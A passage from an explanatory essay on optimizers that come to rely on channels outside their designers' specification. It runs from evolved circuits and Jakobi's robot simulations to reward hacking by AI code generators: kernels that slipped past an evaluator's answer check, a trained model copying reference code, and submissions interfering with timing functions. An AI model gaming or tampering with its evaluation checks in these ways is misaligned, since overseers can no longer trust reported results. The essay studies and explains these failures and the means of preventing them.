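Finally, Thompson loaded the last population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been the best lost about 7% of its score, while another came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the population back, the new best string scored lower and a different one performed perfectly. This is the oven example with real measurements, since the same strings ranked differently on different silicon. The small loss and quick recovery encouraged Thompson to plan an experiment that would score each string on about ten chips at different temperatures.

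### What a later analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a closer study of the circuit. They first drew it as if its cells were ordinary logic gates, which turned out to be partly justified. Whenever the input is high, the loops in two of the circuit's three parts break, and both parts settle within about 20 nanoseconds. The third part holds the output steady. In the 200 nanoseconds after the input falls, the circuit distinguishes the tones by how long the input was high. This is half a cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one.

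This was puzzling because the circuit appeared completely inactive while the input was high. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and neither probes nor a detector they built to catch very short pulses found activity in any loop. Yet something had kept track of the time. They ruled out several explanations, including heat generated by the circuit itself, and guessed that a small stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it. The behaviour did not appear in a simulation or in a copy they built from separate chips.

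They had more success explaining what happens next. When the input falls, the first part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the unexplained record, and the other two parts convert this oscillation into a steady output. The conversion depends on tiny delays along the wires between the parts. The disconnected cells all lie on or beside those wires, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells, which explained the cells' influence.

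The study also found that the circuit is very unlikely to run normally for months and then become erratic, because every high half-cycle returns it to the same static state. Engineers can evidently rule out one kind of failure without knowing how a circuit works. But this assurance came from examining the finished circuit rather than from how it was designed. It also didn't extend to other hardware, and the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

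### How an amplitude reward produced a radio

The tone discriminator relied on its own chip, but a later Sussex experiment produced circuits that relied on other machines in the room. Layzell had built an "evolvable motherboard", a board whose roughly 1,500 programmable switches can connect plug-in components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how he used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal without any input. The target was 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. In 10 of 20 runs, he got an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts.

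Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby PCs and amplifying them.

The fitness function made this worthwhile. Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed how unlikely it was. Layzell therefore added a reward for the amplitude of the output, a, even if the output was just noise:

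F = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

F = a, if f is 60 Hz or below.

Here f is the average of 20 frequency readings taken 100 microseconds apart, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency.

At the start, when nothing oscillates, candidates differ mainly in a, so selection favours circuits that amplify the many faint signals in the laboratory air. Once the output exceeds 10 millivolts, the frequency meter can register it and the second term starts to count. A circuit that amplifies a fairly steady signal near 25 kHz then scores almost as well as a true oscillator, because the formula doesn't depend on where the signal originates. The test was also short, since twenty readings take 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency. If a signal picked up from the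 air averages 22 kHz during that time, with readings from 20 to 24 kHz, the circuit gets 20/24 × 22/25, or about 73%, of the full frequency reward, however much the signal varies afterwards.

Layzell anticipated one source of outside interference, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, and set the 60 Hz threshold so that the hum would not count as oscillation. A circuit that amplified the hum would still have received the reward for amplitude.

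Nobody had fitted the board with an aerial, but its printed copper tracks acted as one when they led to an open switch, which had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The evidence for this is good but indirect. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person was earthed, so the inputs were certainly sensitive enough to pick up faint fields. Switching off the PCs or enclosing the board in a metal box would have tested the radio explanation more directly. Bird and Layzell say only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

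Other circuits on the motherboard depended on things that no engineer would have drawn in a diagram.

| What someone changed | What happened | Likely channel |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugged the oscilloscope that displayed the output | Circuits from earlier experiments stopped working | The oscilloscope had given them a path to 0 volts |
| Unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench | Some oscillators stopped | A tiny disturbance in the power supply |
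| Reloaded such an oscillator with its switches set in a different order | It failed to start | Charge left behind by one particular sequence |
| Replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones | The frequency changed by as much as 30% | Small differences between the parts |

The oscillator did not need the soldering iron, because after reloading it worked whether the iron was on or off. It stopped because unplugging the iron disturbed it. In Flint's terms, the circuit reached its target from its usual starting point but could not return to it after a push. By contrast, the circuits clearly did rely partly on the oscilloscope, which is awkward for anyone who tests circuits because people used the same instrument to check whether they worked.

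### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed a sensor nobody designed. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), presented it in 1958. As Bird and Di Paolo (2008) describe in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so an established thread drew more current and kept growing, while threads that carried no current dissolved. To train the dish, an experimenter connected some electrodes to an output device and increased the current whenever the device produced the desired output. The extra current allowed more growth but did not determine its shape.

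Stafford Beer, who worked with Pask, remembered the night in 1956 or 1957 when they first got a dish to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London and used the noise of the early traffic. This first trial is weak evidence because Beer's account appeared only in 2001 and he could no longer say exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Pask's own report is more specific. He trained a network of threads to respond to a 50 Hz tone and then to distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone, which took about half a day. He also grew networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

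The task resembles Thompson's, but the optimization was structured differently. Thompson's PC stored the candidates and his chip ran them, whereas the threads in Pask's dish did both, and nobody had encoded a search space. Pask emphasized that the designer of such a machine need not specify the set of things it might become. Vibration, heat, chemicals and magnetic fields could all reach the liquid, so any of them could become an input if it affected how much current the dish received.

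### Variables that the observer has to add

Peter Cariani, a researcher in hearing and adaptive machines, has used Pask's dish to develop a general account of novelty. Cariani (1998) starts with machines whose sensors are fixed. The designer of such a machine has to foresee every feature that the task requires, because no amount of computation on the other features will supply a missing one. A device that builds its own sensors is partly free of this limit, and Cariani calls that freedom epistemic autonomy. At the time, Pask's devices seemed to him to be the only artefacts that had found their own criteria of relevance.

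Cariani identifies this kind of novelty by its effect on an observer's model of the system, an approach he calls emergence relative to a model. *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) sets it out as a test to apply when the system's behaviour changes. If the observer can still predict the behaviour with the categories already in the model, the system has only recombined existing elements. If the observer needs a new category or measurement to predict well again, the system has created something new. *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux* (Cariani, 1997) compares the first case to writing new strings in an old alphabet and the second to adding a letter. Each new independent variable adds one dimension to the observer's model.

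An engineer might predict the motherboard's output y from the switch settings x and the time t, as y = g(x, t). This model would fail for the radio circuits as soon as someone switched off the PCs. To repair it, the engineer would have to measure the surrounding radio field r and write y = g(x, t, r), even though the switches haven't changed. In the terms used earlier, r has moved from the omitted variables u to the listed variables s. Cariani's test detects the circuit's reliance on r through the observer's need to add it to the model.

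Cariani accepts that, under this test, novelty is always relative to an observer. A radio engineer who had included r from the start would find nothing emergent about the same circuit in the same room. An observer who forgot about temperature would find something emergent in every chip when heat changed its behavior. The test is therefore of little use until someone states the observer's model and gives a reason to think it was competently made. We have such a reason for the motherboard, because Layzell was an expert who had considered interference and written a precaution against it into the score.

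The causal path does not depend on the observer. If the PCs are switched off, the output changes for both engineers, although only one of them is surprised. This fits the weaker relational view, in which the boundary is still physical.

### Whether a simulation could do the same

Bird and Layzell conclude that evolving a genuinely new sensor in simulation is practically impossible. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor, and will include only the parts of the environment they consider relevant, because otherwise the simulation would run too slowly. The programmer therefore fixes the possible interactions between the device and its surroundings before the search begins, and the search can only choose among them.

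In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) trace the difference to three properties that the evolved radio shares with Pask's ear. Both devices are situated in the physical world, both consist of elements without a fixed function, and those elements respond to many kinds of stimulus. A transistor has a fixed function when a designer treats it as a switch, but the transistors on the motherboard had none because nothing restricted them to switching.

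The failed simulations support this argument. Layzell's simulated oscillators did not oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance expected on the board. The oscilloscope case is more complicated, because the circuit did work in a standard simulator when the experimenters represented the oscilloscope as a resistance. But they could include the channel in the simulation only after someone had discovered it on the bench.

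Much of the argument depends on how much computing power a simulation would need. A simulation could contain the laws of electromagnetism and a detailed description of the board, the PCs and the room, instead of a list of sensors and stimuli. An aerial might then evolve in it without anyone having listed aerials. Bird and Layzell could reply that running such a simulation for thousands of generations would take too much computing power, which is probably right, but this makes their claim one about resources. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether a purely computational process can generate new elements of this kind.

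In his version of the claim, Cariani argues that computation alone cannot create new elements unless it has states or processes hidden from the observer. A real simulator may well have some, because it is a program running on a machine, with rounding errors and perhaps mistakes that its author has never noticed. The argument from fixed interactions applies to the simulation that the experimenter meant to write, but the actual software may allow other interactions.

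### A fixed search space and a wider domain

Thompson's algorithm could produce the same 2¹⁸⁰⁰ strings in its last generation as in its first, and Layzell's could only change the settings of the same switches throughout. Neither search space grew, yet the circuits came to use more of the world than their designers had described. This directly challenges the Utrecht author's argument that a program cannot step outside the space its designers defined. His premise is correct here, since every candidate was a legal string of bits. But a string of bits does nothing until someone loads it into hardware, and the hardware determines what the resulting circuit is connected to.

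The three readings of "it stays in its domain" therefore give different results for these experiments. Both algorithms pass on the permitted-output reading because they emitted only switch settings, and on the planning reading because they made no plans. They fail on the causal reading because several of the best scores depended on channels outside the specification.

These experiments show that evolved circuits can rely on their surroundings, but they show very little about how circuits affect those surroundings. Nobody reported that an evolved circuit had disturbed other equipment, and neither score rewarded a circuit for doing so. An aerial that receives can in principle also transmit, but a 50-millivolt signal on a laboratory bench poses little threat to other equipment.

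These experiments also provide only part of the comparison that the question needs. Thompson kept the candidates and the algorithm fixed while he varied the chip region and the temperature, and this changed both the scores and which string scored best. That is good evidence that the boundary does not belong to the optimizer alone. But he did not run a different kind of search on the same silicon. Simple trial and error would probably have found similar tricks if it had found any solution, because any method that selects by score would favor a circuit that scores well on real hardware. Layzell's 20 runs suggest that the environment doesn't settle everything either, since half of them ended with a proper oscillator and half did not, although the board and the algorithm were the same each time.

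A change to either the environment or the optimizer could have restored the intended boundary. A metal enclosure would have kept out the radio waves. An encoding that could not express an open switch at the end of a long copper track would also have worked, provided that no other arrangement on the board could act as an aerial. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand, and object only that they would also rule out the unconventional designs the two were looking for.

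### Whether a blind optimizer has a domain to leave

A sceptic might say that none of this counts as leaving a domain. A genetic algorithm has no representation of a task, a laboratory or a radio. It copies and alters strings, and the resulting circuits obey the same physics as any other object. On this view, the word "boundary" describes only the designer's surprise, and the lesson is that Layzell wrote a poor fitness function.

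The criticism of the fitness function is fair, though Layzell probably could not have done without the reward for amplitude. The designer's intention sets the intended domain, and a designer can intend limits for a process that understands nothing. The rest of the objection therefore fails, because it depends on the optimizer having to understand the domain. Layzell wanted a component that produces 25 kHz on its own. A product containing one of the radio circuits would have stopped working away from the PCs, even though the algorithm had no concept of a PC.

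The sceptic is right that some dangers do not arise when the optimizer is blind. If Layzell had shielded the board, the algorithm would not have tried to get around the shield, as Omohundro's chess robot might. It would have kept scoring circuits, and those that depended on radio would have scored badly. A barrier against a blind optimizer has to block the right channels, but it does not have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past it.

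The algorithms' lack of understanding did not prevent them from relying on the hardware's unlisted properties, and was part of the reason they did. A chess search that uses a fixed model of the board can prefer a move only for reasons contained in that model. Thompson's and Layzell's algorithms had no model and used whatever scores the hardware returned, so anything that affected the hardware could affect which candidates survived. Because this influence comes through the scores, a system that understood its task far better would be subject to it too if its scores came from trials on real equipment. Thompson could have excluded the silicon's unlisted properties by connecting his algorithm to a simulator instead of a chip, without changing the code that selected and bred the strings.

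## Controllers and programs evolved in simulation

A simulator would have kept the silicon's unlisted properties from affecting Thompson's scores, but the software's own unlisted properties could have affected them. A simulator's specification is the rules its author meant to write, but a search scored by the simulator can come to rely on anything the software actually does, including its rounding errors, memory limits and bugs.

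### Exploits in simulated worlds

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. One is the tic-tac-toe case that came up in the debate about chess. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one entry used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. The units that encoded the move used an exponential function, so the coordinates could become enormous.

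Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side would take a terabyte, far more than a student's computer held in 1997.

This is a real counterpart to the chess story about closing other programs. The network emitted only coordinates and had no representation of memory, yet its score depended on a crash outside it. A change to either the network or its opponents would have prevented the crash. An output encoding limited to nearby squares would have made the move impossible, and opponents that stored only the occupied squares would have survived it.

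A numerical error was enough in another case. In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, which learned to walk, jump and swim in a simulated world. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps of length h and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The errors are small for slow movements and large for quick ones. A frictionless spring shows why. If it swings with angular frequency ω, Euler's method multiplies its energy by

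1 + ω²h²

at every step, although its true energy never changes. With ωh at 0.01, the spring gains about 1% in 100 steps. A spring that swings ten times as fast gains about 170%.

Some of Sims's creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly, and accumulated errors in the simulator pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims had meant to simulate ordinary physics, but the search scored creatures under physics in which twitching created energy. After he corrected the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that ordinary physics allows, so changing the environment was enough to remove their reliance on the errors.

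Lehman and colleagues also describe an outside effect that reached beyond a single trial. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, researchers scored each changed program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and to all its peers, which were still broken. A single deletion was enough because it changed the conditions for every later trial.

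Lehman and colleagues picked the stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The stories are good evidence that a simulation can leave channels open, but they can't be used to estimate how often a search finds one.

### Faults in the programs that score generated code

Language models now write many of the candidates in this kind of search, and the evaluation programs that score those candidates can have faults too. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a graphics processor. Language models propose kernels, an evaluation program checks their answers and times them, and an evolutionary procedure builds on the fastest. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code.

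Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged its system had found a fault in how the evaluation program handled memory. In a number of cases, this let kernels avoid the check on their answers. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a related fault in a widely used kernel benchmark, where code that did no work could pass because of how the evaluation program reused memory. The candidate and the program that judges it run on the same machine, so the memory they share is a channel between them, like the oscilloscope on Layzell's bench.

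*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana AI's follow-up, estimated how much such faults can inflate results. On 200 tasks from KernelBench, the company's newer system produced an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when the researchers excluded the tasks with loopholes. The two averages cover different tasks, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the loopholes contributed, but some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. KernelBench also tested each task on only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could pass even if it worked on no other. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) traces that failure to the measurement protocol, which never required a test on inputs outside the benchmark, even though people took the kernels to work for a whole class of inputs.

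*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write kernels, and first tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the optimizer. The small model used at the start often earned its reward by copying or calling the reference code it was supposed to replace. The developers reasoned that it could rarely write a correct kernel, so the copies were probably the only answers that earned anything, and training reinforced them. Switching to a larger, more capable model made this shortcut less attractive, but the scoring program still permitted another. On some tasks, the larger model rewrote only the simple operations and left the one worth speeding up in its original form. The developers then changed the scoring program to give zero reward to any answer that still contained the original library's operations.

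Submissions still exploit more careful evaluation programs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for doing so. The largest group, with 259 kernels, calculated at lower precision than the task specified and converted the result back before the check. Another 134 interfered with the functions that measure time. The low-precision kernels took advantage of a tolerant check but stayed within their own calculation, and a user who didn't need the precision might be happy to have one, whereas the kernels that interfered with timing changed something outside their own task.

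### Making selection enforce the boundary

All these repairs came after someone noticed a particular fault. Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at Sussex in the 1990s, proposed a more general remedy. He wanted to score candidates so that those relying on a simulator's peculiarities would lose to those that did not, without anyone having to catch them individually.

Robot controllers evolved in simulation tend to fail on real robots, a problem known as the "reality gap". Evolving controllers on a real robot is slow, and researchers feared that an accurate simulation would be slower still. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulation can be incomplete and needs to be accurate only about the things that a successful controller uses.

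| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base set | The real interactions between robot and environment that the designer chooses to model, because they are enough for the task |
| Base set aspects | The parts of the simulation that represent the base set |
| Implementation aspects | Any other features of the simulation that a controller could come to depend on, although they have no basis in reality |
| Base set exclusive | Describes a controller that depends only on base set aspects |
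| Base set robust | Describes a controller that still works despite the differences between the base set aspects and the real interactions they represent |

Implementation aspects are unavoidable because a simulation has to be complete even where its designer has no information. If the designer models only how a robot senses straight walls, the simulation still has to return some reading at a corner. Jakobi argued that a controller will perform its task reliably on the real robot if it is both base set exclusive and base set robust, though it may behave quite differently than it did in simulation.

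Being base set exclusive is a form of freedom from reliance. If the simulator is the substrate, the base set aspects are the listed variables, b, and the implementation aspects are the omitted ones, m. A controller x is base set exclusive if J(x, b, m) = J(x, b, m′) for any two versions, m and m′, of the implementation aspects. The notion is useful because Jakobi also explained how to evolve such controllers with an ordinary genetic algorithm.

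Each controller goes through several independent trials, and its fitness is the average score:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ J(x, b, mᵢ).

At the start of each trial, the simulator draws a new version of every implementation aspect. A controller that depends on a particular version does badly when a different one is drawn, which lowers its average score. In the long run, selection therefore favours controllers that ignore the implementation aspects, because their scores don't change with the draw. Jakobi calls a controller "reliably fit" if it scores highly in every trial. Any such controller must be using something that stayed dependable throughout, and the designer has tried to leave only the base set dependable.

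### The sensor that reads between 0 and 13

One of Jakobi's examples is a sensor that returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The interval is part of the base set, because the real sensor behaves that way. But the programmer must also decide how the simulation generates a value within the interval. It might always return 7, or return values from across the whole range. Unless the real sensor generates its values in the same way, that rule is an implementation aspect.

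Suppose the sensor reads between 0 and 13 for a dark wall and 14 or 15 for a white shape. Controller A treats every reading except 7 as the shape. Controller B treats every reading of 14 or more as the shape. If simulated walls always read 7, neither controller makes an error in simulation, and selection can't distinguish them. On a real robot, where walls give many different readings, A will mistake most of the wall for the shape.

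If the simulator instead draws a whole number from 0 to 13 at the start of each trial and uses it as the wall's reading throughout that trial, A succeeds only when the number is 7, which is one trial in 14. In eight trials, B succeeds eight times and A succeeds 0.6 times on average. The genetic algorithm is unchanged and has no information about real sensors, but it now selects B.

The variation needs to occur between trials. Adding plenty of random noise to every reading is not enough, because a controller can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial. For example, it could treat flickering readings as the wall and steady ones as the shape. In experiments that Jakobi and two colleagues reported in 1995, controllers evolved to use the simulator's extra noise and then failed badly on the real robot. The remedy is to include some trials with no flicker.

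Base set robustness also requires variation, but less of it. The designer estimates how inaccurate the model of the base set is, and varies that model from trial to trial by enough to cover the error. A controller tuned to one exact wheel speed will then be less fit than one that corrects its course as it moves. With too much variation, no reliably fit controller evolves. Jakobi relied on this as a safeguard, because a very crude simulation with enough variation is more likely to produce no successful controllers at all than to produce controllers that succeed in simulation but fail on the robot.

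### A maze made from two corridors

Jakobi first tested the theory on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and reached a T-junction, where it had to remember which side the light had been on and turn that way.

Jakobi's simulation contained no T-junction. The simulated robot drove along a straight corridor, and after a set distance the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another corridor. It then faced a wall with open space on both sides, as it would at a real junction, but behind it was a continuous wall where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials they were as high as possible, in some low and in others random. He also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 cm,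 the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

Reliable controllers evolved in around 1,000 generations, which took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded a typical controller onto the Khepera and ran 60 trials in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way in every trial. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in the simulation, so the controller's independence from corridor width extended at least a little beyond the range Jakobi had selected for. But this was one controller in one type of maze, and 60 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

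### Triangles, squares and disco lights

Jakobi's other test used the Sussex gantry robot, a camera suspended from a frame, which had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the real equipment. Those controllers were about 80% reliable under the right lighting, but they failed if someone opened the blinds. The controllers failed completely when the laboratory installed the "disco lights", lamps that switched on and off at different frequencies. They relied on the lighting much as Thompson's circuit relied on its temperature.

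Under the disco lights, a camera pixel pointing at a dark wall could return almost anything from 0 to 13, and one pointing at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Jakobi modelled only these intervals and the robot's movement. In each trial, the simulator made the values within these intervals flicker over time, change with the direction the robot faced, or stay constant. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value from 0 to 15, so they were not dependable. Jakobi also shifted the camera's angle and the positions of the shapes slightly between trials, because the real mirror was misaligned and warped. He varied the robot's momentum and wheel speeds because the real drive belts were loose and the rollers slid.

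After nearly 6,000 generations, Jakobi tested a typical controller 200 times with the disco lights on. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In one failure, Jakobi's body had blocked the lights while someone polished the rails. In three others the robot ran out of time, and he could not explain the last one.

Jakobi changed the optimizer as well as the environment, so this result doesn't clearly show that the environment sets the boundary. He first tried the control architecture and genetic algorithm from the earlier experiments, but no reliable controllers evolved in repeated runs. He concluded that the original controllers probably could not cope with so much variation, and replaced them with a more flexible type of network. The improvement over the earlier results therefore came from the new simulation and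 the new search together. Varying the environment removed the reward for relying on the wrong things, but the failed runs show that this was not enough to produce a controller that worked without them.

The successful runs also complicate the question of where the boundary belongs. During evolution, the simulator enforced the boundary by making everything outside the base set unreliable. After Jakobi loaded the controller onto a robot, the simulator no longer enforced it, but the controller still ignored the lights, so it had kept a boundary that its earlier environment produced.

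### What the designer did not think to vary

Jakobi's method depends on the designer's list as much as the bakery did. He writes that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them, because most are accidental results of modelling and "can be subtle and hard to spot". If the designer misses an aspect, it stays the same in every trial, and a controller can depend on it and still be reliably fit.

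In a March 1997 draft, Jakobi wrote that reliably fit controllers are "guaranteed" to meet his two conditions and therefore to work on the real robot. He is more careful in the journal version, where he says that the method forces controllers to meet the conditions and that with enough variation we can be "extremely confident" of the result. He also admits there that it may be very difficult to ensure that all the versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common.

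Sims's swimmers show how hard that can be. If Sims had suspected his time step and varied its length h at random between trials, the amount of energy a twitch created would have changed, but a twitching creature would still have gained energy in every trial, because 1 + ω²h² is greater than 1 for every h. To make the gain unreliable, he would also have had to vary the method of calculation, for example by running half of the trials with a version of Euler's method that loses energy. He could have thought of that only if he already understood the error.

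Randomization works well once someone has found the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which poison. The highest-scoring networks ignored the objects almost entirely. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its previous response. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem. In Jakobi's terms, the order was an implementation aspect. But the experimenters identified the order as the problem only after they noticed that the best networks had almost no connections and investigated why.

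### Variation that nobody has to list

Testing on physical copies of a device, like the bakery's different kitchens, can avoid the need for the list. Thompson planned a test on about ten chips that would have used such copies, and Thompson and Layzell later studied robustness in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* suggests that, with some engineering allowances, circuits like Thompson's tone discriminator could work across devices and conditions.

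Testing a circuit on several chips follows Jakobi's logic, but the variation comes from differences between the chips. If a circuit relies on a stray capacitance that is suitable in only half of all chips, the chance that it is suitable in all ten randomly chosen chips is about 0.1%. The engineer does not need to know that the capacitance exists. The test protects much less against rare faults, since a circuit that works on 95% of chips has a 60% chance of passing on all ten. It also doesn't protect against reliance on anything the chips share. If all ten sit on one bench with the same oscilloscope, a circuit can rely on the oscilloscope, as Layzell's did.

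Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to get similar protection by varying the controller itself. He evolved neural networks to walk a simulated four-legged robot over a wall. In some runs, the program added small random numbers to a network's connections each time it built the network from its stored design, leaving the design unchanged. Ground friction stayed constant throughout evolution. When Stanton then varied it, networks from the ordinary runs did significantly worse, while those from the noisy runs showed no significant change.

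This suggests that variation in one place can protect against variation somewhere else, which would make it less necessary to identify every implementation aspect. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because a randomly chosen result from the noisy runs beat one from the ordinary runs about 76% of the time with varied friction, compared with 75% with constant friction. Most of the advantage therefore came from better walking in general. Stanton also tested only friction, and only in simulation, so the result is weak evidence about channels that connect a controller to the real world.

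Robotics researchers now train controllers in many versions of a simulator, with random values for properties such as friction, mass and lighting, and call this domain randomization. The technique has the same structure as Jakobi's method, and its protection also depends on which properties the designer randomizes and over what range. Lange and colleagues apply the idea to generated code. Their replacement for KernelBench runs each kernel from several initial states and on several input configurations, so a kernel with fixed answers for one of them should fail on the others. Varying the inputs does not catch a kernel that interferes with the clock, because the clock is the same in every test, so they need separate precautions, such as measuring the running time in several ways.

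### Outside effects, and tests that select for the wrong thing

Randomization also discourages an outside effect only if the score depends on that effect. If the tic-tac-toe contest had included opponents that stored their boards in different ways, the distant move would have crashed only some of them, and selection would have favoured good play more strongly. But a network that played well and also happened to fill the computer's disk would keep its high score, however much the opponents varied.

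In a later paper, *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors, using a simulation that was accurate only for successful walking. In the simulation, even a raised leg pushed the robot a little, with less force the higher it was. This is physically wrong, but the fastest simulated robots were those that lifted any leg moving in the wrong direction as high as possible, which is also how a real robot should walk. He reports that the controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot. The simulation did not model what happens when legs collide or the robot's belly drags on the ground, because a successful controller never gets into those situations. If a damaged motor put the real robot into one of them, we could not predict from the controller's evolution what the robot would do or what it might break.

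The method also requires that selection rewards the same behaviour that the trials are supposed to measure. An experiment by Charles Ofria, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, shows what can happen when it doesn't. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. An organism could run its code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. To prevent mutations from increasing the replication rate, Ofria tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent.

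Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then did what Jakobi's theory would recommend, and gave the test the same random distribution of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards performs the task with probability p. The chance of both is

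p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. A quarter of such mutants would pass the test and then benefit from the task.

In Jakobi's experiments, a controller could succeed only by doing well in the trials. Ofria's organisms had to do badly in the test and well everywhere else, so selection favoured any difference in performance between the test and the normal environment, including one produced by chance. He eventually stopped replication rates from increasing by tracking them along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

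## Learning rules that leave an open channel unused

Jakobi changed the simulation and the search together, so we can't tell from his robots how much each contributed to the boundary. A cleaner comparison keeps the environment fixed, with a profitable channel open, and changes only the learning rule, the procedure that determines which results make a behaviour more or less likely. Two research groups have made such comparisons and found that some learning rules leave the channel unused while others exploit it. This is the strongest evidence so far that a boundary can lie in the optimizer.

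### Predictors that change what they will have to predict

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its readers or by changing who they are. If inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers, and the remaining readers click more predictably, its accuracy goes up. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases like this, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it receives later. Sometimes designers want such a change, as when a collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts. But the recommender's designers wanted better predictions about the readers they had, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish that improvement from one caused by a change in readership.

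Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether it affects a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would take up that behaviour, and hidden if the learner would not. In a realistic system, a hidden incentive is hard to tell from one that the learner has not yet managed to exploit. So they built two "unit tests", tasks simple enough that any learner sensitive to the channel should find it.

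In the first test, a predictor guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, the same guess lowers the next round's expected squared error by 1. The reduction is about four times the increase, but the guess is worthwhile only under a learning rule that counts the next round's error.

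The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round and costs 1 in the next. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, usually multiplies a reward one round away by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Choosing to cooperate therefore changes the agent's discounted total by

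−1/2 + γ,

so cooperation pays only if γ is greater than 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, which should make the agent defect. Defection counts as passing the test, even though it earns less, because it shows that the agent is not investing in its own future circumstances.

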